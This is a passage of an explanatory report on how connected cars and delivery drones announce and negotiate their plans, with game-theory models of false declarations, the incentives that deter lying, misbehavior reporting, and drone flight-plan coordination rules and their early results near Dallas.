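Nearly all the failed negotiations happened because the other car was already taking part in another maneuver. Lost messages caused less than 0.1% of attempts to fail at every density. The simulation exaggerates the failures involving busy cars, because a car could repeatedly send requests to the same busy car.

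When two cars agreed on a lane change, it took place as planned 69% of the time in the lightest traffic, but only 36% of the time in the heaviest. In most of the other cases, the requesting car couldn't change lanes before time ran out because vehicles around it had braked or changed lanes unexpectedly. In a few, it moved into a different lane from the one it had announced.

One failed maneuver is weak evidence that a car was insincere, because sincere cars also fail often. Suppose one requesting car in twenty never intends to change lanes, and the others fail 64% of the time after an agreement. The insincere cars would account for about 8% of the failures (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.64) ≈ 0.08). The similar calculation in the first section, which assumed that sincere cars fail 15% of the time, put the insincere share at about a quarter.

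That 15% came from the 2025 study by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, which compared cars that shared their planned paths with cars that had to predict one another's. In the heavier traffic, at 25 vehicles per kilometre per lane, sharing cut failed lane changes from 5.2 to 1.6 per vehicle per hour and raised successful ones from 5.1 to 6.2. The results were similar when a stationary vehicle blocked the right-hand lane.

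But these figures are close to a best case for intent sharing. The program worked out where the surrounding vehicles would go by using the same rules that it used to move them, so each simulated car had nearly perfect knowledge of honest plans. The cars didn't exchange plans that might turn out to be wrong. Cars with intent sharing also took account of every vehicle up to 500 metres ahead, while cars without it predicted the paths of only their nearest neighbors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from looking further ahead rather than from knowing the plans of nearby cars.

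Real radios might not deliver all that information. When Wang and colleagues sent intent messages on two highways in Michigan, reception on a rural stretch stayed fairly reliable up to about 200 metres and then declined, although some messages arrived from up to 1,000 metres away. Heavy traffic, buildings and overpasses made reception drop sooner and more steeply on an urban highway.

A car requesting a lane change may be able to ask another vehicle if its neighbor can't help. In their 2026 simulations, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues let the requesting car consider up to four vehicles in the next lane instead of only the nearest one behind it. Between 20% and 30% of the resulting maneuvers used the second vehicle, while the third and fourth made little difference. Cars completed more lane changes in total, and the success rate stayed about the same. Having more vehicles to ask also makes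 any single refusal less important.

### Tests with real vehicles

In the track tests introduced in the first section, Wang and colleagues measured how much time an announcement can save. At the Mcity test track in Michigan, a stopped driver waited to merge while a second car approached at about 48 km/h from 150 metres away. The later the computer's warning came, the more time the driver had to start merging.

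| Approaching car | Warning with position and speed only | Warning with intent messages as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Cruise control at a steady speed** | 2.7 s | 3.4 s |
| **Human driver slowing down** | 2.8 s | 5.0 s |

The intent message helped most when the approaching car was going to slow down. At first, the car's position and speed were almost the same whether or not it was going to slow down, so the computer couldn't distinguish the two cases without the message.

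In other trials, drivers started to merge at various times before or after the warning. Every driver who started before the warning merged ahead without a conflict. Some who started just after it also succeeded, while others came into conflict with the approaching car, so the warning was cautious but not absurdly so. (For safety, the approaching car drove in a different lane from the one the merging driver was entering.)

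Wang and colleagues then used recorded driving data to simulate a merge onto a real highway. Without intent messages, the warning came after 3.1 seconds. It came after 4.3 seconds with messages covering the next 5 seconds, and after 5.2 seconds with messages covering the next 10. Losing some messages did little harm if the car sent them often. When the car broadcast a 5-second plan ten times a second, the average warning time barely changed even if only a fifth of the messages arrived.

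Both experiments used honest announcements. On the track, the researchers set the announced ranges from earlier runs of the same maneuver. In the simulation, they took the ranges from the recording of what the car went on to do, so the announcements could not be wrong. The experiments measured how much time a car can gain from an accurate announcement, but did not test how often announcements would be accurate in ordinary traffic.

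The Mcity cars shared their plans but didn't negotiate. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, 2026) describes a proving-ground demonstration of negotiation using messages from the draft ETSI standard. The prototype had a Level 3 highway system, which drives the car under certain conditions but needs a person ready to take over. When a neighboring car announced that it intended to cut in, the prototype slowed to open a gap, and the other car moved into it. The demonstration shows that automated cars can complete such a negotiation in real time, but it doesn't test what they would do if one had a reason to back out.

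### What an acceptance is worth

An accepted request isn't a commitment as defined in the first section. The car that accepts can still keep its speed, and nothing in the negotiation penalizes it for doing so. ETSI wants receiving vehicles to detect and report misbehavior, but a car that plans to comply when it accepts and later changes its plan hasn't necessarily misbehaved.

The request normally passes both tests from the previous section. If the gap opens, the requesting car benefits from using it, and a car that had no reason to change lanes would usually gain nothing from making another car brake. The acceptance fails the first test. Braking delays the assisting car slightly whether or not the requesting car believes the acceptance, so a purely selfish car would keep its speed.

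ETSI expects cars to cooperate anyway, at least when a roadside unit suggests the maneuver, because everyone benefits from better traffic in return for a "minor occasional slow down". This is a good argument for car owners as a group, but a single car benefits from other cars' help even if it never helps anyone. A manufacturer could program its cars to keep their promises, but other cars cannot check this, as the first section explained.

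Yet the acceptance leads both cars to change their planned trajectories, and the requesting car prepares for a gap it would not otherwise expect. The design can tolerate a weak promise because the requesting car doesn't act on the promise alone. In ETSI's lane-change example, it changes lanes only after its own sensors confirm the gap. If the other car never makes room, the requesting car stays in its lane and has lost a few seconds.

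This caution makes cooperation less efficient. ETSI describes a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic after a roadside unit has asked an oncoming car to make room. The waiting car can wait until it detects a large enough opening, or it can start turning earlier, relying on the oncoming car to make room. Starting early saves time, but ETSI warns that it places much higher demands on everyone involved.

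If each vehicle remains responsible for its own safety, cars can agree only to maneuvers that each can manage alone. ETSI gives the example that slowing down is unlikely to endanger a car, whereas reducing the distance between cars does. An agreement to drive closer together could save road space, but it would be dangerous if one car broke it.

The Mcity system takes the riskier approach of relying on the announcement, which is where the extra 0.7 to 2.2 seconds came from. A computer that had to keep the driver safe even if the announcement was false would lose that time.

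## False declarations between vehicles

In the lane-change simulations and track tests, every car declared its actual plans. A car might declare false plans if doing so saved it time, and one part of the European design makes this easy.

### The cooperation cost

An optional extension to ETSI's basic concept lets cars attach a "cooperation cost" to each trajectory they exchange. The cost ranges from −1 to 1, with negative numbers for a benefit and positive ones for an inconvenience. A car gives −1 to the trajectory it would follow if there were no other vehicles, and 1 to the most inconvenient one it would accept to help another vehicle. It uses its own internal cost formula to place other trajectories in between.

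ETSI doesn't standardize the formula because it regards benefit and inconvenience as subjective, and it expects different manufacturers' cars to assign different numbers to the same trajectory. As a shortcut, it also lets manufacturers set the top of the scale by adding a constant to the cost of the current path. Suppose a car's formula assigns a cost of 10 to its ideal path, 20 to its current path and 25 to a path that lets another car in. If the manufacturer adds 20 to the current path's cost, the scale runs from 10 to 40 and letting the other car in scores 0. If it adds only 10, the same maneuver scores 0.5. The second setting makes the car look much more inconvenienced, although neither score is false.

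A car could just as easily exaggerate on purpose. Suppose two cars add their numbers and go ahead with a request if the total is negative, so that −0.6 from the asking car outweighs 0.4 from the other. The asking car then gains by always reporting −1, and a car that would rather not brake gains by reporting 1. Neither can check the other's number, because the formula behind it is private.

### How much a biased request can convey

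The model from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), introduced in the first section, can be used to calculate how much information an exaggerating car conveys. The example below applies the model to two cars and is not part of the ETSI design.

Let *t*, between 0 and 1, be how much room the asking car needs. As far as the helping car knows, every value is equally likely. The helping car chooses how much room to give, *y*. Its loss is (*y* − *t*)², which is smallest when it gives exactly what the asking car needs. The asking car's loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², which is smallest when it gets *b* more than it needs. Both cars know *b*.

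If the helper believed exact figures, a car with a need of 0.3 and a *b* of 0.1 would report 0.4. Suppose the cars use only two messages instead, "low" for needs below some cutoff *c* and "high" for needs above it. The helper's best response is the middle of the range that the message covers, which is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". A car whose need is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages, or cars close to the cutoff would send the wrong one. The amount it wants, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

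*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + ¼

This gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*. With *b* = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the helper gives 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A car with a need of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Cars with smaller needs honestly send "low" because "high" would get them far more room than they want. With *b* = 0.25 the cutoff falls to 0 and the messages carry no information. According to a 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, which derives the same cutoff, no other equilibrium is informative once *b* reaches 0.25.

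More messages need a smaller conflict of interest. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a general condition under which each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a *b* of 0.1 leaves room for just two. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.)

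This vagueness also hurts the asking car. Its average loss is 0.041 with two messages, but would be 0.01 if it had to report its exact need. Before it knows how much room it will need, it would therefore prefer to be unable to exaggerate.

Real requests may convey even less information because a car may lose nothing when others overestimate its need. Many requests can also only be answered yes or no, and Wolitzky points out that messages convey nothing if the speaker always wants a yes.

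Choosing between requests can be more informative. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, if a car could mark only one request per trip as urgent, it would have a reason to save the mark for the request that mattered most, though someone would have to count the marks to enforce the limit.

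### Lying about who goes first

A car can also lie about its position or about what it has already decided. In *Deception for Advantage in Connected and Automated Vehicle Decision-Making Games* (2024), Li, Huang and colleagues model two identical cars approaching a crossing without traffic lights. Each car decides once, at a fixed distance from the crossing, whether to pass at full speed or slow down and yield. Payoffs are measured in time lost. In the simulations, each car loses 2 seconds if both yield, and a collision risk counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds for each.

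With perfect information, the car that reaches its decision point first passes and the other yields. Suppose one car is 5 metres ahead of the other, both are travelling at 40 km/h, the road is 10 metres wide and each car is 5 metres long. The formulas in the model then give these waiting times:

| | Leading car waits | Following car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cars are honest** | 0 s | 0.9 s |
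| **The following car lies and the other believes it** | 1.8 s | 0 s |

The following car falsely declares that it has already decided to pass. The leading car's best reply is to yield, since a collision would be far worse than a short wait. The liar saves 0.9 seconds but delays the honest car by 1.8 seconds, which doubles the total delay.

Once the leading car yields, the following car's best action is to pass, as it announced. The plan is also self-signaling, because a car that meant to yield would lose more time if the other car waited as well (2 seconds against 0.9). Only the claim that the decision was already final is false, and a receiver would not detect this by comparing the announced movement with the actual one.

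In the model's other lie, the following car reports a position slightly further forward than its true one when the two cars average their measurements to reduce errors. This works because the leading car is extremely cautious. When the cars are almost level, there is an equilibrium in which the leading car yields if it estimates more than about a 1 in 7,400 chance that the following car has already decided to pass.

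Li and colleagues simulated a false offset of 20 centimetres, with a typical measurement error of 10 centimetres. The leading car gave way over a wider range of distances, and collisions became more likely when the following car was about 15 metres behind, where the two paths only just conflict. But an offset this small can reverse the apparent order only when the cars are nearly level, so it would rarely win a car priority. They didn't simulate the false claim of having decided, which could work at larger distances.

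In this model, deception leaves the two cars jointly worse off than two cars without radios. Li and colleagues argue that connected cars will always deceive for advantage, so other cars will stop believing them and rely on their own sensors. This is the babbling equilibrium from the first section, where the liars lose their advantage too. However, the model has no penalty for lying and the cars never meet again, so it is unsurprising that they always lie.

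*Decision making under deception at intersections* (2025) varies the penalties for delay, discomfort and danger with the probability of deception and the cars' relative positions. In its simulations, deception did much less harm when cars used a Nash equilibrium to decide when to yield. *Strategic coalition based coordination of autonomous vehicles* extends the analysis to groups of vehicles and treats misreporting as a rational choice by ordinary vehicles rather than as an attack.

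A road authority could reduce the temptation to lie by shortening the wait that lying avoids. At 60 km/h, the lie in the table would save 0.6 seconds instead of 0.9. Letting cars cross closer together would also help, but both changes would leave less margin for error.

### Paying for the truth

Vehicles benefit from exaggerating because a bigger claim is no harder to make than a smaller one. A payment can remove this incentive if the amount doesn't depend on what the paying vehicle reports.

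Suppose the asking car reports what a gap is worth to it and the helper reports what braking would cost. If the first figure is higher, the helper opens the gap and the asking car pays the helper's figure, say 10 cents. If the gap is worth only 6 cents to the asking car, claiming 15 would get it the gap at a loss of 4 cents. If the gap is worth 15 cents, an honest report leaves the asking car 5 cents better off, and no other report would do better.

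The helper needs an incentive to be honest too. If it were paid the cost it reported, it would inflate that cost. If it receives the asking car's figure of 15 cents instead, it can't change the amount by lying, so it does best to report its true cost. But the asking car pays only 10 cents, so someone else has to supply the other 5. Economists call this payment scheme the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when either side's figure might be the higher one, no voluntary scheme can get honest reports and open every worthwhile gap without outside money.

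A fixed price avoids the shortfall. If the price of every gap is 12 cents, each car only has to say whether it accepts, and neither gains by lying. But a gap worth 11 cents to one car would never open, even if opening it cost the other car only 5 cents.

Any such scheme would have practical problems on a motorway. The cars would have to settle a payment worth a few cents within a second or so, and someone would have to decide who pays when heavy traffic prevents an agreed lane change. Rich owners could buy priority from poor ones. A car might linger beside a slip road to collect money for getting out of the way. Payment also requires identifying the cars, which makes it harder to protect their owners' privacy.

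A rule that binds the helper could help considerably without money. Wolitzky notes that a listener who can commit to a decision rule can bring about more outcomes than cheap talk allows. In the earlier example with *b* = 0.1, suppose the helper must give whatever room the other car requests, up to a limit of 0.9. The asking car then gets slightly more than it needs in most cases, but the helper's average loss falls from 0.031 with two messages to 0.009. The rule has to be binding because a helper free to choose would see a request for 0.4, infer a need of 0.3 and give only that, and asking cars would start to inflate their requests again.

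### What a signature proves

J3186 relies on digital signatures for security. The sending car signs each message with a secret key and attaches a certificate containing the matching public key. The receiver uses the public key to check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message.

A valid signature proves that the message came from the holder of a particular certificate and reached the receiver unchanged, but not that the contents are true or that the sender means to carry out its plan. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022) call false messages with valid signatures "authenticated-but-wrong" in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*.

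Certificates can make some private facts verifiable, because they can include permissions. If only ambulances can obtain a certain permission, a signed message that uses it is good evidence that the sender is an ambulance. An ordinary driver has no similar way to prove that they are late for a flight. Signatures also make it hard for a car to deny later that it sent a false message.

### The threats to J3186

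Monteuuis and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm identified 16 possible attacks on J3186. They rated eight as high risk, one as medium and seven as low. They rated each attack on how easily someone could repeat it, how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to detect, then took the majority of these three ratings as the overall rating.

Some of the high-risk attacks involve invented vehicles or maneuvers that would occupy the same space at the same time. Others use speeds far above or below those of the surrounding traffic, or announce a maneuver so long that it blocks all others. The remaining two are refusing requests and leaving them unanswered. Most of the low-risk attacks use badly formed messages or impossible values, such as a car wider than its lane.

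Monteuuis and colleagues considered five of the eight high-risk attacks easy to detect if cars use the suggested checks. The risk ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, and some of the explanations for them don't fit. For example, the reason given for the high impact of overlapping maneuvers is that the receiver can't decode the message.

None of the 16 attacks involves accepting a request and then failing to make room, or exaggerating a need. The closest is refusing every request. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest detecting this by looking for an abnormal number of refusals, but J3186 allows cars to refuse, and a car may do so because it is busy with another maneuver.

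### Checking messages against the road

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes two main kinds of economic model. In one, speakers can keep quiet but can't lie, because others can verify what they say. In the other, which includes Crawford and Sobel's, they can say anything. Sensors and maps make part of a car's message verifiable, as in the first kind. A camera can show whether a car is in the announced position, and a map can show whether the announced lane exists.

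A receiver can also compare a plan with what the sender does next. ETSI notes that an agreed maneuver should appear in the ordinary position messages from both cars. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest checking these messages against the announced maneuver for inconsistencies. A dishonest sender could falsify both, so the receiver's own radar and cameras provide a better check.

Suppose a requesting car estimates a 90% probability that another car will keep its promise to brake, but after a second the other car hasn't slowed. If cars that keep this promise take more than a second to slow 20% of the time, the probability falls to 64% (0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.64). After another second without braking, the requesting car might give up. This protects it whether the other car lied, changed its plan or had to keep its speed because a lorry was close behind.

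Punishing the other car would require knowing which of these happened, and motion alone can't show that. Motion also can't show how urgently a car needs to change lanes. The false claim in Li's model would also go unpunished, because the car making it then drives exactly as it announced.

### Reports and revocation

A car that detects a false message can report it to a central authority, following the procedure in ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026). The car runs its checks and, if the result is worth reporting, prepares a signed and encrypted report that includes the original message as evidence. It sends the report when it has a suitable connection, perhaps through the owner's home Wi-Fi or at a charging station. The authority investigates and can start the process of revoking the sender's certificate, after which other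 cars should no longer trust messages signed with it.

The reporting system is too slow to help the car that received the false message, which has to protect itself immediately. It can still deter later false messages, although ETSI doesn't expect every observed case to lead to a report.

The specification defines misbehavior as sending false or misleading information, whether on purpose or by accident. This definition makes sense for protecting other road users, since a car with a broken position sensor can be as dangerous as one that deliberately sends a false position. It's less suitable as a basis for punishment.

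In 2022, Monteuuis and colleagues noted that the draft ETSI standard left reports about maneuver messages for a future version. ETSI published versions in January 2023 and January 2026. The 2026 version has a general report format and specific formats for European position and hazard messages and the American basic safety message, but still has no specific one for maneuver messages. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a general report format and the contents of reports on particular kinds of misbehavior.

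### When a penalty deters lying

A selfish car has no reason to lie if

*gain from lying* ≤ *probability of detection* × *penalty*

If time is worth €15 an hour, the 0.9 seconds the liar saved at the crossing are worth about 0.4 cents. If the authority catches one lie in a thousand, a fine of €3.75 is enough to offset that gain. Even a low detection rate can deter lies this small, as long as the authority rarely punishes honest cars.

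That is difficult when honest cars often fail to do what they announced. In the heaviest simulated traffic in the previous section, 64% of agreed lane changes didn't happen as planned, although every car was sincere. Suppose an authority fined the requesting car after every such failure, and an insincere car never changed lanes. The insincere car would always be fined, but an honest car would be fined 64% of the time, so lying would increase a car's expected payment by only 36% of the fine. To outweigh a gain of 0.375 cents from lying, the fine would have to be at least 1.04 cents. Honest cars would then pay an average of 0.67 cents per agreement, more than the liar stood to gain, and some would probably stop asking for help.

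The authority could instead fine a car only after 20 straight failures. If failures are independent, an honest car in this traffic would fail every time in only about one in 7,500 runs of 20 attempts, while the insincere car would always do so. But a smarter liar could avoid the fine by completing a lane change now and then. The authority would also need to know that all 20 failures belonged to the same car.

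### Reputation among strangers

Other drivers can impose a penalty without any authority by refusing to trust a known liar. Suppose trust saves a car *v* seconds in each later encounter, and δ is the probability after each encounter that there will be another with someone who recognizes the car. The expected number of future encounters is δ/(1 − δ). If a detected lie ends all trust, lying doesn't pay when

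*gain from lying* ≤ *probability of detection* × *v* × δ/(1 − δ)

If a lie saves 0.9 seconds, the probability of detection is 50% and *v* is 0.5 seconds, lying has no net benefit when δ is at least 0.78. Delivery vans that use the same depot every day might have a δ of 0.99, so a van that lied would be delayed by an average of about 25 seconds through lost trust. Two strangers on a motorway might have a δ of 0.01, which makes the expected delay less than a hundredth of a second.

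A shared record could raise δ, since a car would then face consequences even from cars it had never met. But V2V systems make such a record difficult to keep by design. Cars sign their messages with short-term certificates, or pseudonyms, because a permanent identifier would let anyone with a few receivers track their movements. When a car changes pseudonym, its reputation with other cars disappears. If those cars distrusted every new pseudonym, they would also distrust honest cars that had just changed theirs.

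ETSI requires that a report not let the authority link a car's short-term pseudonyms to its long-term identity, so twenty reports about one car under twenty pseudonyms could look like twenty isolated failures. Revoking one pseudonym would also do little good if the car could switch to another, so an effective penalty has to stop the car from obtaining new certificates.

A car that ignores a known liar's messages can also harm itself, because it may miss a useful warning or brake unnecessarily. After a single lie, both cars might therefore do better to restore trust. But if liars expect to be forgiven, the threat of being ignored deters them much less.

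A car's manufacturer is easier to hold responsible than the car itself. Owners are unlikely to write the software that decides what a car announces, and a manufacturer, unlike a car, can't change its name every few minutes. If a manufacturer programmed a million cars to make ten of these false announcements a day, its customers would save time worth about €37,500 a day. But the same false announcement would appear in millions of messages, and an inspector could test one of the cars under controlled conditions, where no lorry or lost gap could explain why it didn't do what it announced.

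## Drone flight plans registered before takeoff

Before each takeoff, companies that fly delivery drones over the same suburb register where and when the drone will fly, and their software normally rejects a plan that overlaps an earlier one. Nobody keeps a record like this when one car agrees to make room for another.

The technical rules are in ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548. Operators adopt it voluntarily unless a regulator requires it. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), which has applied since January 2023, sets the legal framework for U-space. U-space is airspace that a member state has designated, where drones may fly only with the support of certain digital services. EU guidance names F3548 as a possible way to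 comply with the regulation, according to ASTM's notice of planned changes to the standard, *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*.

### One flight from filing to landing

Suppose a company wants to fly a parcel to a house 3 kilometres away. Its service supplier, which runs the planning software and may be the company itself, divides the route into a chain of airspace boxes, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. ASTM calls each timed box a 4D volume and the whole chain an operational intent. A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses a 600-metre box in 30 seconds. If the supplier allows 20 seconds on either side for wind or a late departure, it reserves the box for 70 seconds.

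The supplier then searches a shared index, the discovery and synchronization service, for nearby flights. The index holds only each plan's approximate location and the contact details of the supplier that manages it. The search returns every plan that overlaps, but sometimes also one that is only close. The supplier fetches the full plans from the other suppliers and compares them with its own. Two plans conflict if a volume from one and a volume from the other share at least one point in space and overlap in time.

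If there is a conflict, the supplier can try another route or departure time, though F3548 doesn't prescribe how. Once the plan is clear, the supplier marks it "accepted" and makes it available to the other suppliers. Every change to a plan gives it a new version number, so nobody checks against an old copy. When the drone is ready to leave, the operator tells the supplier, which changes the plan's state to "activated". After the drone lands, the plan is "ended" and the supplier deletes it.

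In U-space, a drone operator has to ask its provider for permission twice. The first request includes the drone's path and timing, its serial number, the operator's registration number and the procedure for a lost radio link, among other details. The provider accepts the request only if the flight doesn't intersect any other authorized flight, and otherwise may propose an alternative. Just before takeoff, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorization and waits for confirmation. The provider can still change the authorization during the flight, for example because a crewed aircraft nearby has an emergency.

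Under F3548, regulators rank flights by priority, and a lower-priority flight must plan around a higher-priority one. If two flights have equal priority, the one planned later must plan around the other, unless the regulator allows them to overlap. The EU regulation puts special operations, such as police and medical flights, first and handles all other requests on a first come, first served basis. These rules settle who goes first without negotiation.

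### When a drone leaves its volume

Under F3548, operators must plan flights so that the drone is inside its activated volumes for at least 95% of its flight time. A drone could therefore spend one minute of a 20-minute flight outside them. Under the EU regulation, which sets no figure, the provider states the permitted deviation when it accepts a request. An operator that can't stay within that deviation must request a new authorization.

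F3548 has two states for flights that go wrong.

| | Nonconforming | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | The drone leaves its volumes, starts too early or late, or stops reporting its position for too long | The drone can no longer follow its plan, or has been nonconforming for too long |
| **Change to the plan** | The supplier adds volumes that cover where the drone may go | The supplier replaces the original volumes with new ones |
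| **Way back** | The drone returns to a plan that doesn't conflict with others | None; the flight can only end |

The supplier notifies other suppliers whose flights overlap or are close to the new volumes. Those suppliers can then request the drone's current position, which they can't do while a flight is going to plan. Suppliers must plan later flights around a nonconforming drone. If a flight is already in the drone's way, that flight's operator must decide whether to change its route or take avoiding action.

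In U-space, the provider alerts nearby operators, other providers and air traffic services, which must acknowledge the alert. But each member state decides whether to require this monitoring service in a given airspace. F3548 also lets suppliers leave out these alerts, which it treats as a separate role. A supplier that coordinates flight plans must at least track how well its operators keep to them over time.

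The 95% rule doesn't establish how safe the system is, because a drone could be one metre or a hundred metres outside its volume for the other 5% of the time. To calculate a collision risk, Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024) had to assume in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* that drones' positions follow a normal distribution. They concluded that suppliers should leave a buffer between plans. F3548's definition of a conflict allows two volumes to lie almost side by side.

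ASTM estimates that coordinating plans makes mid-air collisions between participating drones about 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The reduction depends mainly on how many drones take part and how often they deviate from their plans.

### What binds the operator

A registered plan changes what others may do, so it isn't cheap talk. Once a supplier has accepted it, later flights of equal or lower priority have to avoid it. The operator that filed it has more freedom. It has committed to keeping its drone out of everyone else's airspace, but it can still cancel the flight.

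An operator usually gains little by flying outside the airspace volumes it declared. It chose them to suit its own drone, and outside them the drone might hit someone else's. A shortcut could save a few seconds, but losing permission to fly could end the operator's business. Even a small chance of detection may therefore satisfy the deterrence condition from the previous section.

EU law requires operators to comply with their authorizations, although the U-space regulation itself sets no fines for those that don't. Authorities can suspend or revoke a service provider's certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration reviews suppliers before accepting their services. Its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires suppliers that detect conflicts and monitor conformance to submit a report from an accepted automated testing system.

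Some of these tests, from the open-source project InterUSS, check that the shared index refuses unauthorized changes to a plan and unauthorized attempts to register a flight directly as nonconforming or contingent. The second check matters because a plan in either state can overlap other plans without their suppliers' agreement.

Monitoring depends partly on the operators being monitored. The position reports come from the drone's own system, and F3548 lets operators detect their own deviations by methods the authority has approved. An EU operator can also act as its own service provider, so the company with the most reason to hide a deviation may be the one that has to report it. Neither system relies on radar or rivals' cameras, which could expose a false position report.

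Unlike a car's changing pseudonyms, the unique number on a U-space authorization lets authorities identify the flight, its operator and its provider. They can then build up a long record for each operator. But ASTM gives several innocent explanations for repeated deviations, including badly drawn volumes and wrong figures for the drone's performance.

### Filing early and reserving too much

An operator can follow its plan exactly and still abuse the system. If the first plan filed gets priority, operators gain by filing early. Suppose one company takes orders a day ahead and another delivers hot meals within half an hour. If both want the same route at six o'clock, the first company always gets it. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) points out that first come, first served disadvantages operators that can't plan far ahead. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air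 Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites a study in which some fleets were delayed more than others depending on when they filed.

The company that plans ahead could also reserve flights for customers who haven't ordered yet. If cancelling is free, a reservation is worth making however unlikely the flight is. In the terms used for the stag hunt, the plan is not self-signaling, because a company that will probably cancel wants others to keep clear just as much as a company that will certainly fly. A registered plan is good evidence of where a drone will go if it flies, but weaker evidence that it will fly.

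Operators are also tempted to reserve too much space, because a larger volume is easier to stay inside and keeps competitors further away. Doubling a volume's width, height and duration uses eight times as much capacity. ASTM intends operators to use the smallest volumes and shortest times that are safe enough. But Xue and colleagues found no requirement for how to build a plan beyond the 95% rule, which only stops operators from making their volumes too small.

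F3548 limits the total number of corners in a plan, but only to keep the computing manageable. The limit doesn't restrict how much airspace a plan can cover, since a large box has no more corners than a small one.

An auditor could detect some over-reservation by comparing plans with the paths that drones flew. If a drone reserved a corridor 100 metres wide every day and never strayed more than 10 metres from the middle, its operator would need to justify the width. Other cases would be harder to judge. A drone inspecting a roof may need a whole block of airspace because its pilot can't say in advance which parts will need inspecting.

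Lying about priority is harder, at least in Europe. The request must state whether the flight is a special operation, and the provider must check that the request is correct, so a food delivery company can't easily pose as the police. But a hospital's operator might describe a routine delivery as urgent, and the provider would struggle to disprove it. Ordinary flights are handled first come, first served, so their operators have no reason to exaggerate urgency. But this means a flight that could easily wait may block an urgent one.

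### Charging for airspace

A cancellation fee would discourage speculative reservations. Suppose a flight is worth €2 to its operator, which will make it with probability *p* and otherwise pay a fee *f*. Reserving is worthwhile only if

*p* × 2 > (1 − *p*) × *f*

An operator with a 10% chance of flying expects to gain 20 cents by registering a plan, so a cancellation fee of 25 cents is just enough to deter it (0.9 × 25 = 22.5 cents). An operator with a 90% chance of flying would expect to pay only 2.5 cents. Honest operators would pay too when bad weather forced them to cancel, unless the fee allowed for it. The fee also doesn't discourage operators from reserving more airspace than they need, which would require a charge based on how much space they reserve and for how long.

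*Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* considers auctions, which could give a contested route to whoever values it most. Some people consider auctions fair because only the bids count, while others object that some operators have far more money to bid. The paper also discusses ways to measure fairness. One measure is how well the worst-off operator does. Another, proportional fairness, rules out a change if the percentage losses add up to more than the percentage gains. For example, if one operator's benefit rises from 10 to 12 and another's falls from 5 to 3.5, the change is ruled out because the 30% loss is larger than the 20% gain, even though the total benefit rises.

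These arguments explain why charging might help, but they don't show how it would work in busy airspace. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* notes that one study examined airspace auctions from a regulatory perspective without connecting them to specific traffic management actions. An auction between ordinary flights would also conflict with the EU's first come, first served rule.

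F3548 has no fairness requirements, but it requires suppliers to log information that could help ASTM write them later. The planned revision covers priority, negotiation and fairness.

### Experience so far

The FAA authorized Zipline and Wing to deliver packages in the same airspace near Dallas using shared flight plans, a first for the United States (FAA, 2024). In May 2025, Wing and another delivery company, Flytrex, began coordinating their daily flights in the area this way (*Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace*). After its first year, the American program had 13 participants and supported flights in five states, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace. By January 2026 it had 17 participants.

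The most detailed figures come from Little Elm and Wylie, near Dallas. Unmanned Airspace reports that Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries there in January and February 2026. Their operations overlapped on 30 of the 31 active days, for more than 10 hours a day. Dronelife (2026) attributes to Flytrex the claim that the system resolved every conflict between plans, with "zero airspace conflicts".

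This is encouraging, but the test is modest because software that refuses overlapping plans should produce no overlapping plans. The figures don't include how often drones left their volumes or how long each company waited for the other. If a "conflict" means a dangerous encounter in the air, 8,000 flights without one are still compatible with a true rate of about one in 2,700.

Traffic was also fairly light, averaging about 13 flights an hour or fewer in each place, although daily flights more than tripled between January and February. With so much room, neither company had much reason to hoard airspace. They also dealt with each other every day, so each had a reputation to protect. A crowded city with dozens of operators would be a harder test.

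In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules called Part 108 to make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that the final version was still under White House review, four days before the legal deadline. A companion proposal, Part 146, would require companies that coordinate flight plans or monitor whether drones follow them to obtain FAA certification. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, operators could still provide these services for themselves if they met the same rules.

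Supporters and critics disagree about whether there is enough evidence. In Butterworth-Hayes's article *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM*, Reinaldo Negron of Wing argues that data from the American program and an independent review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory support the safety case. The article also quotes a June 2025 report by government inspectors, who found that the FAA had not yet approved drone flights on a large enough scale.

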